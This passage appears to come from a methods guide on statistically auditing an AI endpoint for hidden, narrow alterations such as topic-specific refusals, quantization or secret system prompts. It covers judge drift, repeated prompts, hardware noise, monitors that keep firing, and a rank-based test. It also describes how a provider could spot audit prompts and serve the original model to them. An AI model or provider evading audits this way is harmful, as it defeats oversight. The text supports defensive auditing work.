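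true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With a sensitivity of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a flagged rate of 10% implies a true rate of 47%. These error rates also shrink the measured difference between two models to 0.19 of its true size. The two-stage plan can detect a 17-point difference in flagged answers, so the true difference would have to be about 90 points. To estimate sensitivity, the defender needs hand-labeled examples of the behavior, and may have to write them if the base model rarely shows it.

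A scorer can also change during the test. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, replaced one Gemini judge with another and found that average scores for the same answers rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter scoring prompt lowered them by up to 0.23. If the defender scores the base model's answers in March and the suspect model's in June, a change in the scorer between those dates looks like a change in the model. The simplest protection is to shuffle all the answers together and score them in one batch.

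Continuous monitoring does not allow that, so Li had the current judge regularly rescore 200 old answers that people had labeled. The answers and labels never change, so only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the human labels. This method detected the new judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another.

### Repeated samples of one prompt

Sending ten prompts four times each on each of 500 topics takes much less writing than sending 40 different prompts per topic, but it also provides less information. Repeated answers to one prompt, like answers to prompts from one template, are equivalent to a smaller number of independent answers. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives an example from an audit of flattery in Gemini models. The audit collected 8,830 responses from only 350 prompts, and the correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171.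 The responses provided as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

Suppose the defender sends each model ten prompts on every topic, four times each, but uses different prompts for the two models. With the same correlation, 40 answers give about as much information as 26 independent ones. By the normal approximation, a threshold meant for 40 independent answers would produce an average of 0.8 false alarms per audit, instead of 0.05. A flagged topic may be a false alarm if its result comes from only one or two prompts.

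Sending the same prompts to both models removes these false alarms, because a prompt that is hard for one model is equally hard for an identical one, but it doesn't restore the lost coverage. If the alteration affects a quarter of the possible questions on a topic, ten prompts have a 5.6% chance of missing it, however often the defender repeats them. With 40 different prompts, the chance is about 1 in 100,000.

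A defender who must repeat prompts can divide the number of answers by the design effect to get the effective sample size. The design effect depends on the correlation between answers to the same prompt, which a small pilot will not measure well. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate this kind of correlation. A defender who collects only one answer per prompt does not need to estimate it.

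### Hardware differences and legitimate updates

Server load and chip type can slightly change the answers of identical models. *DiFR* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

The effect is largest in long answers, where one different token can change all the text that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much accuracy varied between computing setups. For a small reasoning model on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the standard deviation reached 12.6 percentage points at one batch size. For two models that write shorter answers, it stayed below 3 points.

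The defender can reduce hardware noise by running both models on the same hardware, or measure it by running the base model on two different machines. This noise usually appears as small differences on many topics, while a narrow alteration produces a large difference on one.

Legitimate updates also affect many topics. Suppose a harmless update raises refusals from 5% to 8% on every topic. About a third of the time, at least one of the 500 topics would cross the nine-refusal threshold, and the defender might mistake it for the altered topic. The defender can identify the real cause from the totals, since the suspect model would refuse about 1,600 of the 20,000 requests, compared with 1,000 for the base model. A narrow alteration with *d* = 0.4 would add 16 refusals to the total, well within the chance variation of about 44.

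After an announced update, the defender needs to know whether any topic changed more than the others. The simulation can be used to test this if it takes the suspect model's overall shift as the starting point for every topic. It cannot distinguish tampering from a deliberate policy change on one subject, so the defender should compare any flagged topics with the developer's release notes.

### Repeated looks and monitors that keep firing

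A common industry practice is to apply an ordinary significance test to the most recent scores whenever a new one arrives. Li found that this repeated testing raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from the other. An alarm that disappears as more data arrive is a warning sign of this problem.

The betting tests described earlier allow unlimited checks of the results, but only if their assumptions hold. Many assume that the order of the observations carries no information when nothing has changed. Real data often violate this assumption because neighboring observations resemble each other.

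*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind on five real data streams, including electricity use and road traffic. The monitor tracked the errors of a system that continually corrected its own forecasts. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about 7 of 135 runs should have raised an alarm if the assumption held and nothing changed. All 135 raised at least one, and some raised hundreds. Half of the runs of the full system raised an alarm within about 460 steps.

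When Han and Qu fed the complete system artificial streams without any drift, all 60 runs raised alarms, so the alarms did not require a real change in the data. The code was not the main cause either, since it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that met the assumption. The system's own errors therefore violated the assumption, though the experiment did not show which part of the system was responsible.

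These were forecasting systems, not language models, but a monitor that compares an endpoint with its own past behavior can have the same problem. Server load follows a daily cycle, and customers ask different questions on weekends. Sending each prompt to both models at the same time removes much of this problem, because such changes then affect both sets of answers. Han and Qu recommend that anyone deploying such a monitor also report how often it raises an alarm on clean data. The defender can measure this by running the monitor on two copies of the base model under the same conditions. If it keeps raising alarms there, an alarm about the suspect model is weak evidence of a real difference.

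### Prompts that look like ordinary use

If a provider recognizes half of the defender's prompts and answers them with the original model, an on-topic effect of 0.5 shrinks to 0.25. The power of the one-stage plan with Fisher's test then falls from 88% to 10%.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that is difficult to recognize. It sends each prompt to the suspect endpoint only once, and the prompts come from WildChat, the collection of real conversations. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model on their own computer, where extra queries are cheap. The test works as follows:

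1. Get one answer to each prompt from the endpoint and 100 from the trusted copy.
2. Score every answer by its log-rank. At each position, the trusted copy orders all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the positions of the chosen tokens in that order.
3. Find where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 trusted scores, breaking ties at random.
4. Check whether these positions, taken over all prompts, are evenly spread.

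If an answer consists of the trusted copy's first, first and fourth choices, its log-rank is (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3, or 0.46. An answer full of unlikely tokens scores higher. In symbols, the position of the endpoint's answer is

*r* = (number of lower trusted scores + *U* × number of equal ones) / 100

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1. If the models are identical, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the trusted ones, so *r* is as likely to be near 0.1 as near 0.5 or 0.9. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of whether numbers follow a given distribution, measures how far the observed values depart from an even spread.

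Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with the Hamming test, which also used 100 queries to the endpoint but sent each of ten prompts ten times. In most experiments, they varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from zero to 100% and averaged the power over that range. When the alteration was a hidden system prompt that disabled safety behavior, average power was 86% to 90% for the rank test and 75% to 82% for the Hamming test. For 4-bit versions of three models, it was 39% to 64% for the rank test and 21% to 63% for the Hamming test. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions. The rank test also detected LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples after one pass through the data.

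They also measured false alarms caused by hardware by comparing copies of the same model on two types of Nvidia chip. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the rank test gave false alarms in 6% to 9% of trials and the Hamming test in 8% to 14%.

On one commercial endpoint, the Hamming test reported a difference every time and the rank test only 19% of the time. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the Hamming test's rate fell to 21%.

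For a narrow alteration, the rank test is useful mainly as a check for side effects. With *s* = 0.001, 100 ordinary prompts have about a 10% chance of including one on the altered topic, and one unusual answer among 100 barely affects the result. Zhu and colleagues have also not tried the test against a provider that knows the method and reroutes the prompts most likely to expose the alteration.

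The same precautions apply to the 500-topic plan. Forty questions in a row about one politician, from a new account, look like an audit. The defender can write prompts as ordinary users would, mix the topics, and spread the queries over several accounts and days. The second stage is the most conspicuous because it asks 200 questions on each of only ten topics, so it helps to mix in unrelated questions there.

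### Wording the result

A report of a positive result should give the topic, both rates and the uncertainty. If the suspect model refuses 44 of 200 fresh requests on a topic and the base model refuses 10, the difference is 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 24. The result does not show who caused the difference or why.

A negative result needs to be reported in more detail. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the exact number of trials and events, what counts as one trial, and the smallest effect the test could detect, chosen before the results are known. Across nine safety documents published by AI developers, Kaur found only one measurement of a harmful-answer rate that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials.

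The unit being counted matters as much as the count. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, but the company sampled five responses per prompt, so a reader cannot work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful. Adaptive audits have a similar problem. An auditor who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100.

Kaur also asks for a positive control, a model known to have the behavior. The defender could train a copy of the base model to refuse requests on one listed topic, then have a colleague who doesn't know the topic run the audit. If the audit misses the planted change, a clean result on the suspect model is only weak evidence that the behavior is absent. A single success shows that the prompts, scorer and analysis work together, but it does not prove that the power is 80%.

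For the two-stage plan, an adequate negative report might read:

> The auditors compared refusals by the two models on the 500 topics listed in the appendix, using 40 prompts per topic and one answer per prompt. They then sent 200 new prompts on each of the ten topics with the largest increases in refusals. None of the ten showed a significant difference, at an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. If refusals had risen from 5% to 22% on any one listed topic, the audit would have had an 80% chance of detecting it. The audit could easily have missed a smaller rise, a change affecting only a small part of a listed topic, a change on an unlisted topic, or a change in behavior other than refusal.

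Readers can combine such a report with their own beliefs. Suppose the list covers 90% of the topics somebody might have altered, which lowers the overall power to 72%. A reader who initially thought the model equally likely to have a change of the stated size or no change should still put the chance of a change at 23% after the negative result.
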